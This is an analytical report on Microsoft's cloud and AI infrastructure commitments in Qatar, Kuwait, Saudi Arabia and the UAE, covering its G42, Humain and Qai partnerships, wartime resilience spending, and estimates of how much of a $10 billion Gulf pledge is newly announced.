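In January 2019, the Qatari government gave Microsoft permission to develop the Qatar region, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft's Qatar Azure region to launch in two weeks*. Microsoft announced the project that December and planned to open the region in 2021. It would manage the region through an entity in the Qatar Free Zones, business areas with special terms for foreign companies, and offer Azure first and Office 365 later, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Microsoft announces establishment new cloud datacenter region Qatar strategic partnership*.

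The Qatar region's opening slipped to 2022, although the Qatari IT company Meeza had finished the data centre for Microsoft's equipment in 2021. In Saudi Arabia, too, buildings were later finished before customers could use the region.

Meeza built the data centre, so Microsoft probably rents space there, and its main costs in Qatar would then be servers and rent. *Microsoft Announces Launch of Qatar Azure Cloud Region* (Oladimeji, 2022) reported on 19 August that the region opened with three availability zones, so Microsoft may also use other buildings. Qatar's communications ministry held the official launch on 31 August (MCIT, 2022).

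Qatar's cabinet approved a policy framework for cloud computing on 1 June 2022, shortly before the region launched, and a data law was forthcoming, according to Qatar News Agency's *MCIT Launches First Cloud Data Centre Region in Qatar* (2022). At the launch ceremony, Microsoft signed a memorandum with the country's investment promotion agency, IPA Qatar (2022), to promote Qatar as a place to do business.

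Microsoft says it was the first global cloud provider to earn Qatar's National Information Assurance certification, which shows that an organisation meets the country's information security standard. The certification makes it easier for ministries to put sensitive systems on Azure.

### Qatar's users and later additions

One of the first customers was the Supreme Committee for Delivery & Legacy, which prepared Qatar for the 2022 World Cup, according to ITPro's *Microsoft opens first data centre region in Qatar*. W.Media's *Microsoft Opens 1st Global Data Center Region in Qatar* also lists the communications ministry and TASMU, the government's smart-city platform.

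In a June 2024 statement that also described Microsoft's cloud region, MCIT (2024) listed winners of awards for digital transformation and AI, including Qatar Airways, the electricity and water company Kahramaa, the Supreme Judiciary Council and Al Jazeera. The awards suggest that large Qatari organisations were adopting AI, but they don't show how much those organisations used the region.

Microsoft does not appear to have announced another data centre in Qatar in 2025 or 2026, but it announced two new services. At the Web Summit in Doha in 2025, it agreed with MCIT to offer government bodies Azure OpenAI, which lets customers build their own software on OpenAI's models. Microsoft can often supply the computing power for those models from data centres it already has.

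The second came three weeks after the September pledge, when Microsoft and Meeza said they planned to offer Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud in Qatar, according to Gulf Times' *Meeza, Microsoft to bring Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud to Qatar* (2026). The service runs on Azure Local, software that provides Azure services on equipment outside Microsoft's own data centres. A ministry could keep its most sensitive systems at Meeza, reach them through the government's own network instead of the public internet, and back some of them up to Azure.

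That plan would give Qatar more digital resilience at little cost to Microsoft. Meeza will supply the data centre, hardware, connections and day-to-day management, while Microsoft supplies the technology. Most of the investment will therefore be Meeza's, so counting the whole project towards Microsoft's $10 billion would overstate what Microsoft is spending in Qatar.

Microsoft does not seem to have ever disclosed the cost of its Qatar region. For the UAE, it published several years of figures and wrote that it believed in "being transparent about our investment details". The best-known number for Qatar is a jobs forecast. Lana Khalaf, Microsoft's general manager in the country, told the newspaper The Peninsula in 2022 that the data centre would create 24,000 jobs "in the economy of Qatar". Data centres employ few people, so most of those jobs would have to be at other companies, and the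 forecast can't be used to estimate what Microsoft spent.

Some of Microsoft's future spending in Qatar will only keep the cloud region at its present size. If servers last about six years, those it installed for the 2022 opening will need replacing around 2028, well before the pledge ends. However, new servers can usually do more work than the ones they replace.

### What Microsoft and Kuwait agreed

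Kuwait signed its agreement with Microsoft on 5 March 2025, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait partners with Microsoft to drive AI innovation and digital growth* (2025). Two public bodies represented the government: the Central Agency for Information Technology, which coordinates government computing, and the Communication and Information Technology Regulatory Authority.

The next day Microsoft (2025) announced its "intent to establish" an "AI powered Azure Region" in Kuwait. It gave no cost, site, number of availability zones or opening date. "AI powered" probably means that the region would have chips for running AI models, but Microsoft did not specify how many or what kind.

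Microsoft had only stated an intention, but parts of the announcement sounded firmer. Judson Althoff, then the company's chief commercial officer, said "we are building the cloud infrastructure". Al Bawaba's *Microsoft announces plans for AI data centers in Kuwait* (2025) described a plan for several AI data centres. That does not necessarily mean a larger project, because a cloud region normally consists of several data centres.

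The partners also planned a technology hub with an AI innovation centre, and a centre to advise organisations on moving to the cloud. They would train workers and build a cybersecurity platform for the government using Microsoft's security tools. The government promised to give its employees Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The government was therefore becoming a large customer as well as a host. Its payments for Copilot are revenue for Microsoft and should not count as investment in Kuwait. But the promise of a large customer makes building a region there less risky for Microsoft.

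Kuwait's investment authority, KDIPA, had also given Microsoft approval to set up a local company, which is a much earlier step than getting permission to build on a particular site.

### Kuwait since the agreement

Microsoft has carried out some of the agreement, but there is little sign of progress on the region itself.

At an AI summit in Kuwait in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that the government's IT agency was using an "Azure Landing Zone" to help 44 public bodies move to the cloud. A landing zone is a prepared set of accounts, network settings and security rules. It doesn't require a site in Kuwait, and until the region opens, anything these bodies run on Azure itself has to be hosted in another country. The 44 bodies are a sign of demand for a local region, but Microsoft gave no news of it at the summit.

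Two weeks later, the government and Microsoft launched a training programme called Kuwait Skills. Arab News' *Kuwait launches digital skills drive with Microsoft to boost AI* (2025) still described the cloud region as planned. ServerNews did too in September 2026, after Microsoft made its Gulf pledge.

Microsoft opened its innovation centre in Kuwait on 15 November 2026. The communications minister and two Microsoft executives spoke about turning AI experiments into useful services, according to Kuwait News' *وزير الاتصالات* (2026). Kuwait News reported separately that the prime minister and the head of KDIPA also attended. Neither report mentions the announced cloud region.

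Microsoft did not name a site or a date at the opening, though it would have been a natural occasion to do so. This is some evidence that the company was not ready, but not strong evidence, because the event was about the innovation centre and the war had given companies a reason to keep quiet about data centres. Microsoft could also have bought land or started design work without announcing it.

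The centre is an older promise that could easily be mistaken for a result of the September pledge. Microsoft opened it less than eight weeks after the pledge but had agreed to it twenty months earlier.

Microsoft has announced a Kuwait region, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public record of a site, building permit, construction contract or opening date for it.

### A new project and a new budget

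Microsoft announced the Kuwait region in March 2025, so it was not a new project in September 2026. But if the pledge includes money to build it, that money could still be newly announced, because Microsoft had not publicly committed any sum to Kuwait before.

One could reasonably object that the pledge only puts a number on spending that the March 2025 announcement already implied. A cloud region is expensive to build, so anyone who read that announcement should have expected Microsoft to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. The same reasoning applies to the servers that the Saudi sites still need.

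Money that Microsoft firmly commits to Kuwait can more reasonably be counted as newly announced than money for equipping the Saudi sites, because the company had promised less in Kuwait. In Saudi Arabia, it had committed to three availability zones and told customers when they could start using them, so it had to equip the sites to keep its word. In Kuwait, it had stated an intention without giving a size or a date. It could have built a small region, waited until the 2030s or dropped the idea without breaking a specific public promise.

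The September pledge is a weak commitment to Kuwait because its $10 billion total covers four countries and doesn't specify Kuwait's share. Microsoft could meet that target without building a cloud region there. TMTPost reported that the money would "expand" cloud and AI infrastructure in all four countries, but Microsoft has no cloud region in Kuwait to expand.

Money for Kuwait would be new only if Microsoft had not already budgeted for it privately. The company might, for example, have shelved the cloud region because of the war and then revived it for the pledge. Smith's statement that Microsoft kept up its pre-war plans is evidence against this, although the Kuwait plan had no date, so Microsoft could easily have postponed it without cancelling it.

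Replacing servers or paying rent in Qatar is part of Microsoft's existing commitment to run its cloud region there. A previously unannounced data centre or a large addition of AI chips would be new. But without a published budget or capacity for the existing region, outsiders could struggle to tell an expansion from ordinary upkeep unless Microsoft announced the expansion.

### Why Kuwait may need the most building

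Outside the UAE, Kuwait is the only country in the pledge where Microsoft has announced a cloud region but has not visibly started building it. The UAE may still have more unbuilt capacity because of the 200-megawatt expansion with G42, but that project is part of the 2025 UAE plan.

Middle East AI News' *Microsoft, Kuwait plan new AI-ready Azure region* also listed a planned region in Riyadh and counted Kuwait as Microsoft's sixth in the Gulf. That count is doubtful because the article treated Abu Dhabi as a future region, though Microsoft opened it in 2019, and because Microsoft's own list has only one Saudi region, in Dammam.

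Microsoft would have time to build in Kuwait before the pledge ends. The Qatar region opened 32 months after it was announced, while the Saudi one had apparently still not opened by early December 2026, 46 months after its announcement. If Microsoft started work in Kuwait at the time of the pledge and took between 32 and 46 months, the region would open between May 2029 and July 2030. The pledge would cover most of the construction and the first equipment, but few years of running costs. If the pledge stops at the end of 2029, a slower project would run past it.

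Money is a tighter limit, because Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait probably have to share the roughly $2 billion left after the 2025 UAE plan. The Saudi minister gave a figure of $2.1 billion for Microsoft's region in his country. If a Kuwaiti region cost the same, nothing would be left to equip the Saudi sites or run the Qatari ones.

Microsoft therefore probably plans something smaller in Kuwait, at least before 2030, unless its total goes well above $10 billion. It could open with little equipment and add more as customers arrive. It could also rent from a local company, as it probably does in Qatar. The landlord would then pay for the building, and Microsoft would spread its spending over many years of rent.

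A construction contract or a long lease with a data centre operator would be the best evidence that Microsoft is going ahead in Kuwait, especially if it included a price or a capacity in megawatts. A land allocation or an agreement to connect a site to the power grid would also be good evidence, since companies rarely go that far without a definite plan. Microsoft would probably add Kuwait to its list of cloud regions later, as it did with Saudi Arabia, which it labelled "coming soon" long after it had finished the buildings.

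None of these would prove that Kuwait accounts for much of the pledge. Proving that would require Microsoft to publish totals for each country, or at least a budget for Kuwait to compare with the roughly $2 billion left outside the UAE.

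## The national AI companies: G42, Humain and Qai

Microsoft has bought shares in only one of the Gulf's national AI companies, G42 in the UAE. It paid for them in 2024, so they fall outside the September 2026 pledge. Smith says Microsoft plans no capital investment in Humain or Qai. The partnerships could still affect the pledge total, because Microsoft can rent data centre space from a partner and count the rent towards it. The partners also have large building plans, which are easy to mistake for Microsoft's.

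### The G42 stake

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that Smith would join G42's board. He still held the seat in September 2026, according to Geo News.

A minority stake with one board seat does not normally give control. Smith can argue for a new data centre at a board meeting, but G42 decides whether to build it and pays for it. Companies generally include another firm's spending in their accounts only if they control that firm, so G42's construction costs should not appear in Microsoft's capital expenditure.

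Microsoft included the $1.5 billion it spent on G42 shares in its UAE total for 2023 to 2025, so adding it to the September pledge would overstate the pledge by 15%. Some of the coverage makes that mistake easy. *Microsoft adds $2B to its Gulf spending through 2030* (Constantin, 2026) refers to "a G42 campus in Abu Dhabi, where it has invested $1.5B", which could sound as though Microsoft had put the money into the campus.

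The same article has better evidence that the pledge excludes the shares. It cites a Bloomberg report that the $10 billion consists of the $7.9 billion UAE plan and about $2 billion of new money. The UAE plan starts in January 2026, almost two years after Microsoft announced the G42 purchase. TMTPost also said that the pledge includes the UAE plan.

In the 2024 announcement, Microsoft and G42 also said they would support the creation of a $1 billion fund for developers in the UAE and the wider region. That wording commits neither company to a particular sum, and Microsoft's later breakdown of its UAE spending has no separate line for the fund, so counting the $1 billion as Microsoft's money would be a mistake.

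### What Microsoft and G42 do together

Microsoft and G42 were already partners when Microsoft bought the shares. They agreed in 2024 to develop AI services on Azure and offer them to customers in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. In the UAE they work with public bodies and private companies. G42 can bring in customers who want a local supplier. Much of Microsoft's Azure revenue from these services may come from countries outside the pledge.

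Microsoft is the customer in data centres, where G42's subsidiary Khazna is providing the 200-megawatt expansion. Constantin notes that Microsoft gave no update on that project when it announced the September pledge. There is therefore no public sign that the pledge made the project larger.

The companies also founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation with an Abu Dhabi university in February 2025 to promote standards for AI in the Middle East and poorer countries elsewhere. Its cost does not appear to be public, but research and conferences cost little compared with data centres.

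### The assurance agreement

Alongside the share purchase, Microsoft and G42 signed a binding contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between two private companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft says the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards in several areas.

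The security rules cover hacking and physical access to equipment. The rules on export controls and technology transfer are meant to keep American technology from people whom US law bars from having it. Other standards cover data protection and the responsible use of AI.

The companies must also check their customers, a practice that banks call "know your customer". This matters because a Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced chip could rent time on one over the internet, perhaps through a firm registered in a third country. A cloud provider that checks only where its chips are would miss this.

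Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties if G42 broke the agreement and enforce them through arbitration in London. The agreement's full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check how large the penalties are or how often anyone inspects the sites.

Microsoft says it has built "a strong compliance infrastructure" to carry out the agreement. This requires continuing spending on staff and audits. If Microsoft counts that spending in its UAE figures, some of the September pledge will pay for checks it has had to make since 2024.

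### The dispute in Washington

American objections to G42 started before Microsoft bought shares in the company. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. He alleged that it worked with Chinese military and state-owned organisations, and that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, was connected to a network of Chinese companies. Critics feared that American technology sold to G42 would end up in China.

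G42 mainly replied that it was cutting those ties. Peng had told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both sides. Two months later he said it had sold its investments in China. Microsoft's reply was the assurance agreement, which it says it drafted in consultation with members of both parties in Congress and changed in response to their suggestions.

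In July 2024 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to China before its partnership with Microsoft went further. Senator Warren was still raising concerns about China in July 2026, when the Trump administration made it easier to export chips to the UAE.

The strategic case for the deal is reasonable. G42 was going to buy its technology from somebody, and Washington has pushed the Gulf to choose American suppliers over Chinese ones. A company that depends on Azure and Nvidia chips has a lot to lose if the United States cuts it off. Selling shares in Chinese companies and replacing Chinese equipment are also costly, so G42 would have been unlikely to agree to them just for show.

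The agreement is less reassuring as a way of policing G42, because Microsoft, which is supposed to enforce the rules, owns part of G42 and does business with it. Exposing a breach would harm Microsoft's interests, although hiding one would risk its standing with the US government. Export licences gave the government a separate way to impose conditions. Now that Microsoft and G42 can import advanced chips without individual licences, more may depend on the agreement between them.

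The dispute affects the pledge mostly by putting at risk spending that Microsoft had already planned. If a future administration restricted G42 again, Microsoft might have to delay the Khazna expansion or find another landlord. The dispute is no evidence that Microsoft added money in September.

### Humain

Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, according to w.media's *Microsoft and HUMAIN collaborate to advance AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026). It builds data centres, runs cloud services and develops AI models, so it could lease data-centre space to Microsoft, buy its services or compete with it.

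On 26 August 2026, four weeks before the pledge, HUMAIN (2026) announced what it called the first milestone in a long-term collaboration with Microsoft. The companies intend to offer ALLaM, the Arabic language model that the Saudi data authority trained on Azure, through Microsoft Foundry, a service for AI developers. Organisations could also use ALLaM in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example to build an assistant that handles paperwork in Arabic. Engineers from both companies would work with customers' staff to get such systems running.

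The announcement gave no sum of money. It mentioned infrastructure only in a list of areas where the companies "intend to explore" working together later, along with devices and productivity software. That is weaker than Microsoft's 2025 statement of intent in Kuwait, which at least named a cloud region.

The collaboration had grown by 1 September, when the Datatech Times' *Microsoft and HUMAIN launch AI productivity bundle for MEA enterprises* (2026) reported a plan to sell Copilot together with HUMAIN ONE, Humain's AI software for businesses, and run the package on Azure. The companies are aiming for one million users at businesses across the Middle East and Africa.

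The target is for sales. If a million people used the package and their employers paid $20 a month for each, the companies would together take in $240 million a year. Microsoft would have to spend part of its share on computing power, but only spending in the four Gulf states could count towards the pledge, so the cost of serving an office in Nairobi from a data centre in South Africa would not.

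The package is the only part of the Humain partnership that appears to date from September 2026, and it was public three weeks before Smith spoke to Reuters. On the day of the pledge, Smith said only that Microsoft was working with Humain and Qai "in selected areas that are priorities for them".

### Qai

Qai is a subsidiary of the Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund, according to *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office. Unlike G42 and Humain, Qai does not plan to build large language models. PYMNTS's *Qatar Launches National AI Firm as Gulf Tech Investments Ramp Up* says Qai will evaluate existing models and turn them into products. Microsoft would be a natural supplier, since it already sells access to models from several developers.

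There appears to be no published agreement between Microsoft and Qai. Smith's remark to Reuters seems to be the only public evidence that they work together, and he mentioned no project or starting date. It is therefore unknown whether anything in the relationship was new in September 2026.

On 4 October, Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported that Qai would install its own GPUs in a Qatari data centre run by Meeza. Meeza supplies the power and looks after the equipment. Eleven days later, Meeza's plan with Microsoft for a private cloud service was announced, which Gulf Times also reported. The Qai announcement mentions no role for Microsoft, although Meeza is a partner in both projects.

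Qai's largest project is a joint venture with Brookfield, a Canadian investment company. Brookfield (2025) said in December 2025 that it would set up the $20 billion venture to invest in AI infrastructure. The sum is much larger than anything Microsoft has announced in Qatar, and about twice what Microsoft has pledged for four countries. The two partners are providing the capital, and some of it will leave the Gulf because the venture also covers "select international markets". The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026) describes one of its projects, on the estate of the Drax power station in northern England.

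### Separating partners' money from Microsoft's

Smith's statement about capital investment makes it unlikely that the roughly $2 billion outside the UAE plan includes shares in Humain or Qai, but it does not rule out payments to either company for services. For example, Microsoft could rent a data hall from Humain, fill it with its own servers and count both costs towards the pledge.

A payment should count towards the September pledge only if Microsoft makes it, during the period the pledge covers, for its operations in the four countries. Applied to the partnerships, that gives the following results:

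| Arrangement | Who pays for it | What could count towards the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| G42 shares | Microsoft, in 2024 | Nothing |
| 200-megawatt expansion with Khazna | Probably Khazna for the buildings and Microsoft for its own servers | Microsoft's rent and equipment, already in the 2025 UAE plan |
| ALLaM and Copilot package with Humain | Each company for its own work | Microsoft's local staff and computing costs |
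| Qai's chips at Meeza | Qai | Nothing |
| Qai's venture with Brookfield | Qai and Brookfield | Nothing, unless Microsoft becomes a tenant |

Rent is the hardest item to count. Suppose a Gulf company spends $600 million on a data centre and leases it to Microsoft for 15 years from the start of 2028, at $70 million a year. Microsoft would pay $210 million in rent by the end of 2030. A newspaper that added the landlord's $600 million and reported an $810 million investment would be counting part of the building's cost twice, because the landlord recovers that cost through the rent.

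The pledge includes running costs, so ordinary rent could be part of it. Some long leases would add much more, because Microsoft's reported capital expenditure includes leases treated as purchases and records most of their value when the lease begins. If its lease were treated this way, the imaginary data centre could add about $600 million to Microsoft's total in 2028, instead of $210 million over three years, even though the building and the rent would be the same.

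Microsoft has not disclosed which method it uses for the pledge or how it will record the Khazna expansion. If it signs more leases of this kind before 2030, it could reach $10 billion while spending considerably less than that in cash.

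## What the Iran war added to the plan

The Iran war gave Microsoft reasons to spend in the Gulf that it did not have when it drew up its 2025 plans. The company has since promised more cables, better protection for government data, more help against cyberattacks and a new approach to securing its data centres. Only the cables have a stated cost, more than $400 million by 2030, and Microsoft may have wanted some of them before the war.

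### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Attacks during the war hit facilities of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in Bahrain and the UAE. In September 2026 Amazon said it could not restore access to its Bahrain facilities after Iranian attacks. ServerNews concluded that the Bahrain facilities would probably stay offline for a long time.

The consultancy Deloitte dates a ceasefire framework to early April, but threats continued after that. On the day of the pledge, Geo News reported that the UAE had been "largely spared attacks since May", while several other Gulf countries still faced threats. It did not name them, so it is unclear how many of them Microsoft had promised to invest in.

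The attacks show that availability zones protect customers less in a war than in a fire or a power cut, because an attacker can aim at several buildings around the same city on the same night. In that case, a customer needs a copy of its systems in another region. Microsoft has only one region in Qatar and is about to open its only one in Saudi Arabia. Its two regions in the UAE are roughly 130 kilometres apart, close enough for one wave of drones to threaten both.

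It is unclear whether the war damaged or disrupted any Microsoft site. Reuters and ServerNews name only Amazon's facilities in their reports of attacks on data centres, and Smith's published remarks to Reuters do not address the question. This is weak evidence that Microsoft's sites escaped, because the company now withholds even its national spending totals. Microsoft would struggle to hide the loss of a whole region from its customers, but a brief interruption or minor damage might not have made the news.

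### More than $400 million for cables

Reuters reports that the cable money is for "subsea and terrestrial connectivity" across the Middle East. Warner describes it as laying more cables to provide backup connections. Those descriptions could mean different things, because a company can get a connection by laying its own cable, sharing the cost of one with telecoms operators or leasing fibres in an existing cable. Neither account names a route, a partner or an opening date.

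Almost all data that crosses a sea travels through fibre-optic cables on the seabed. When one breaks, network equipment redirects the traffic along other available paths. If those paths have enough spare capacity, users may notice only a slight delay, because the data has further to travel. Otherwise, services slow down or fail.

A second cable route can greatly reduce outages. Suppose a country's only route is down 1% of the time, or nearly four days a year. If the country adds a second route that is just as unreliable but fails independently, both will be down at once only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

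War makes undersea cables more likely to fail together. One attack could cut two cables in the same strait, and a repair ship might be unable to reach either while the fighting continued. Many of the cables that serve Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE's Gulf coast pass through the Strait of Hormuz, beside Iran. For those places, an overland cable through Saudi Arabia would be a better backup than another cable through the strait.

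The second route also needs spare capacity. If two cables can each carry 100 units of traffic and each normally carries 60, a break in one leaves 120 units for the other, which can't carry a sixth of them. For full protection, a company would have to keep both cables at least half empty and pay for capacity it rarely uses.

Microsoft already had a reason to want more cable routes before the war. In September 2025, breaks in several Red Sea cables slowed Azure traffic passing through the Middle East, and the company had to reroute it. The breakdown of the 2025 UAE plan has no separate line for cables, so the $400 million is probably newly announced, but Microsoft could have been considering some of the projects since the Red Sea breaks or earlier. The war made backup routes more valuable, but it may not have caused all of this spending.

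Reports differ on whether the $400 million is part of the $10 billion. ServerNews says it is additional, while Sina writes that Microsoft is "also" planning the cable investment, which fits either reading. Warner mentions the cables and the data centres together as things the $10 billion plan will pay for. Read literally, Eastmoney's *微软计划到2030年在中东地区投资4亿美元用于海底和陆地连接* (2026) says the $400 million covers an expansion of cloud and AI infrastructure as well as cables, but the sum is far too small for that. The item probably combined two separate promises in one sentence.

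The cable money is more likely to be separate from the $10 billion than part of it. Reuters describes the $10 billion as spending in four countries and the cable money as spending across the Middle East, and a cable from the Gulf to Europe would have to cross other countries or international waters. This is only modest evidence, because Microsoft could count the whole cost of a cable towards the countries it serves. The cable money equals about 4% of the pledge, so whether it is included matters little to the headline figure, though it matters more to the estimate of how much is new.

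### Protecting government data and keeping services running

Microsoft's work on digital resilience, a country's ability to keep its data and online services working through attacks and outages, began as emergency help. Smith told Reuters that the company had supported local partners with digital resilience assessments even in the first week of the war. Such an assessment normally identifies a government's essential systems, where each one runs, where the copies are and how long it would take to restore them.

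By September Microsoft was offering a broader programme that included data protection, business continuity and cooperation on cybersecurity, according to Sina. ServerNews adds that Microsoft will expand its commitments on data sovereignty (a country's control over its own data) and keep services running for government bodies.

Protecting data is easier than keeping a service running. If a land registry copies its records to another country every night and a strike destroys its data centre at six in the evening, it loses only that day's changes. But nobody can register a sale until staff have found other servers and set up the software on them. To stay open, the registry would need a second system already running elsewhere with continuously updated records, which could nearly double its computing bill.

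Laws that require data to stay inside a country can be a bigger obstacle to protecting it in a war than the technology, because they can leave every copy within range of the same attacks. Governments can make exceptions, but they need to do so in advance. Ukraine changed its rules shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 so that state bodies could move data to cloud servers abroad, and Microsoft helped with the move. In a Gulf News opinion piece, *Why infrastructure resilience is becoming a strategic advantage*, Nabih argues that mature plans depend less on technical sophistication than on "defined conditions, agreed permissions, and well understood roles".

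The Gulf programme draws on work Microsoft already knew how to do. The company had sold backup and disaster recovery on Azure for years, and had paired its Abu Dhabi region with Dubai for that purpose. The wartime assessments and the wider commitments to Gulf governments came later, so the 2025 plans could not have included them in that form.

Microsoft has not said what any of this will cost, and some of it may bring in more money than it costs, because a ministry that keeps a second copy of its systems on Azure will usually pay for it. Microsoft would have to buy servers and hold some in reserve, though not always in the Gulf. If the safest place for a Kuwaiti ministry's backup is Europe, much of the cost of protecting Kuwait's systems will not count toward the Gulf total.

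Customers may not want to send their data so far. IDC (2026), a market research firm, reported in July that 31% of enterprises treated moving work to local sovereign data centres as a top spending priority, partly because of geopolitical risk. It also found that 37% were designing systems to run across several providers to depend less on any one. Microsoft could win customers from Amazon this way and lose some of its own. But a bank that splits its systems between two providers in the same city is still exposed to an attack on that city.

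### Cyber defence

Microsoft has also confirmed that it will support expanding cyber-defence work in the Gulf and help governments build expertise, according to ServerNews. Because Microsoft has so many customers, it can spot an attack on one organisation and use what it learns to warn others. Its specialists can also help ministries find and remove intruders. This work has no published price. It mostly requires people and software, so it would probably appear in the pledge as operating expenditure, if at all.

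Of the wartime measures, cybersecurity support has the clearest history before the war. The Abu Dhabi Media Office described trust-based technology cooperation between the UAE and the United States as part of the investment Microsoft announced in November 2025, and the company's assurance agreement with G42 already covered cybersecurity and data protection. In Kuwait, Microsoft had agreed in March 2025 to help build a cybersecurity platform for the government. The war may have led Microsoft to expand this existing work by hiring more specialists or offering more help.

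AI-assisted cyberattacks give Gulf governments another reason, besides the war, to want more protection. Fortune (2026) cited a report by Help AG, a security company owned by the UAE telecoms operator e&, which found that AI had let attackers complete their attacks 65% faster in the first quarter of 2026. Some did damage less than 40 hours after getting in. The fighting began two months into the quarter, and Microsoft would have had to respond to faster attacks even without it.

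Nine days after the pledge, Microsoft ranked the UAE among the world's top 12 targets for cyber threats and said its analysis would guide cooperation on cybersecurity (Combs, 2026, *UAE among top 12 targets for cyber threats, says Microsoft*). Microsoft and Help AG both sell security services, so they benefit when governments worry about attacks. Their findings may well be right, but they don't show how much either company is spending in response.

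### Physical security

Microsoft had said before the pledge that it was developing a new approach to the physical security of its data centres. ServerNews reports this without a date or details, but links to another of its articles, numbered just after its April 2026 report on Microsoft's investment in Japan. Because the site numbers its articles in order, the announcement probably came a few weeks into the war, too late to be part of the 2025 plans.

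Data centres had guards, fences and locked server rooms long before the war, and the G42 agreement has its own rules on who can get near the equipment. Those measures keep out thieves and spies but do little against drones. Much of a data centre's cooling and electrical equipment is outdoors or on the roof, so a small explosion can shut down a hall without damaging a server. A company can put walls around generators, store spare transformers nearby or spread its servers over more sites, but it has to rely on the government to shoot down drones.

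Microsoft has not said what changes it will make at its Gulf sites or how much they will cost. If protective work added 3% to the $5.5 billion of capital expenditure in the 2025 UAE plan, it would cost $165 million. Spreading servers over more sites could cost much more, because each site needs its own land, power connection and staff.

### Confidence in the region or the cost of staying

Warner called Microsoft's plan "a vote of confidence" in a region whose technology ambitions the war had put in doubt. Smith's remarks support this, since he said Microsoft was keeping its pre-war plans and adding to them, and described the result as "an aggressive spending schedule". If Microsoft had lost faith in the Gulf, it could have delayed its unfinished projects and blamed the war without surprising many people.

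Deloitte and IDC also see commercial reasons for confidence. Deloitte argues that the conditions delaying projects in the short term are increasing demand for sovereign cloud, local digital services and resilience. IDC says the turbulence has not changed the Gulf states' long-term economic ambitions, and that technology companies are matching them with large investments. But IDC's list of investments includes Amazon's $5.3 billion for Saudi Arabia, which Amazon announced in 2024, so that commitment is not evidence of confidence in the Gulf after the attacks.

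The pledge may also partly reflect the higher cost of staying. Microsoft cannot move its Saudi buildings to a safer country, and many of its customers need their data kept in their own country. It would have good reason to protect those sites even if it had become less optimistic about the region. Building there has probably also become more expensive. Deloitte describes pressure on supply chains and a continuing risk to shipping, and ServerNews reported that the war worsened shortages of construction materials and data centre components.

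Suppose a company planned before the war to spend $1 billion on data centres, and protective walls, spare parts and more expensive materials then raised the cost to $1.1 billion. The company could truthfully say it was sustaining its plans and adding to them, but its customers would get no more computing power than it had first planned to provide.

New capacity, such as a second Saudi region or more megawatts in the UAE than Microsoft planned in 2025, would be better evidence of confidence than a larger budget. The reports of the September pledge mention no such project. The only wartime promise with a stated price is for cables, which Warner describes as backup, and that spending fits better as a cost of staying in the Gulf than as a sign of confidence. Still, Microsoft would have little reason to invest in subsea cables, which engineers normally design to last 25 years, if it expected to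 leave soon.

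## Working out how much of the $10 billion is new

About $2.1 billion of the September 2026 pledge, or 21%, is probably newly announced. This is the $10 billion total minus the $7.9 billion that Microsoft had already said it would spend in the UAE. The figure could be about $3.5 billion if Microsoft started counting spending toward the pledge in September 2026 instead of January. The amount Microsoft would not otherwise have spent is probably less than $2.1 billion, but outsiders can't calculate it.

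### Subtracting the 2025 UAE plan

Subtracting the $7.9 billion UAE plan from the $10 billion pledge leaves $2.1 billion of new money. This estimate depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the pledge includes the whole UAE plan. TMTPost reported that it does, and the Bloomberg report cited by Constantin gave the same split, with about $2 billion of new money. If both reports were wrong, the entire $10 billion would be newly announced.

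Microsoft's training target gives this assumption some support, because it also seems to combine earlier promises. Sina reports that Microsoft will continue a plan to help more than 4.2 million people improve their AI skills by 2030. The company had already promised to train three million people in Saudi Arabia and one million in the UAE. If the target includes both groups, about 95% of it was already public.

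The basic sum also assumes that both totals are exactly at their stated minimums, but Microsoft gave each as "more than" a round number. If the pledge were 5% larger, at $10.5 billion, the remainder would grow by almost a quarter, from $2.1 billion to $2.6 billion. Rounding in the UAE figure matters much less because Microsoft gave it to the nearest $100 million.

The true total is probably not close to $11 billion. In its November 2025 post, Microsoft rounded one sum up to "almost $2.4 billion", so it would probably have called $10.9 billion "almost $11 billion". Even at $10.9 billion, the newly announced part would be only $3 billion, or 28% of the total.

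The UAE plan also includes cost of goods sold, which the pledge may not. If Microsoft left it out of the pledge, and it made up half of the $2.4 billion of UAE running costs, only $6.7 billion of the UAE plan would be in the pledge and the remainder would be $3.3 billion. Microsoft is unlikely to have left it out, because that would have meant dropping a large expense it had counted ten months earlier and announcing a smaller headline figure.

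An accounting change between the two announcements could also affect the result. Microsoft counts finance leases as capital expenditure and treats operating leases as ordinary rent. One test for a finance lease is whether it lasts for most of the building's useful life. In July 2026, Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres to 25 years, so a 15-year lease now covers 60% of a building's life instead of all of it. The investment newsletter techstock01 reports in *Microsoft* that chief financial officer Amy Hood said more of the company's future data centre leases would therefore be operating leases.

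Suppose the 2025 UAE plan included a lease that Microsoft expected to record as a $500 million purchase. Under the new treatment, Microsoft might count only the rent due by the end of 2029, which would be three years at $50 million a year. The UAE's share of the September total would fall by $350 million, and the rest of the total would rise by the same amount, even though the building had not changed. Microsoft has not said how much of the UAE plan consists of leases or whether it recalculated the plan before September.

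### Allowing for different dates

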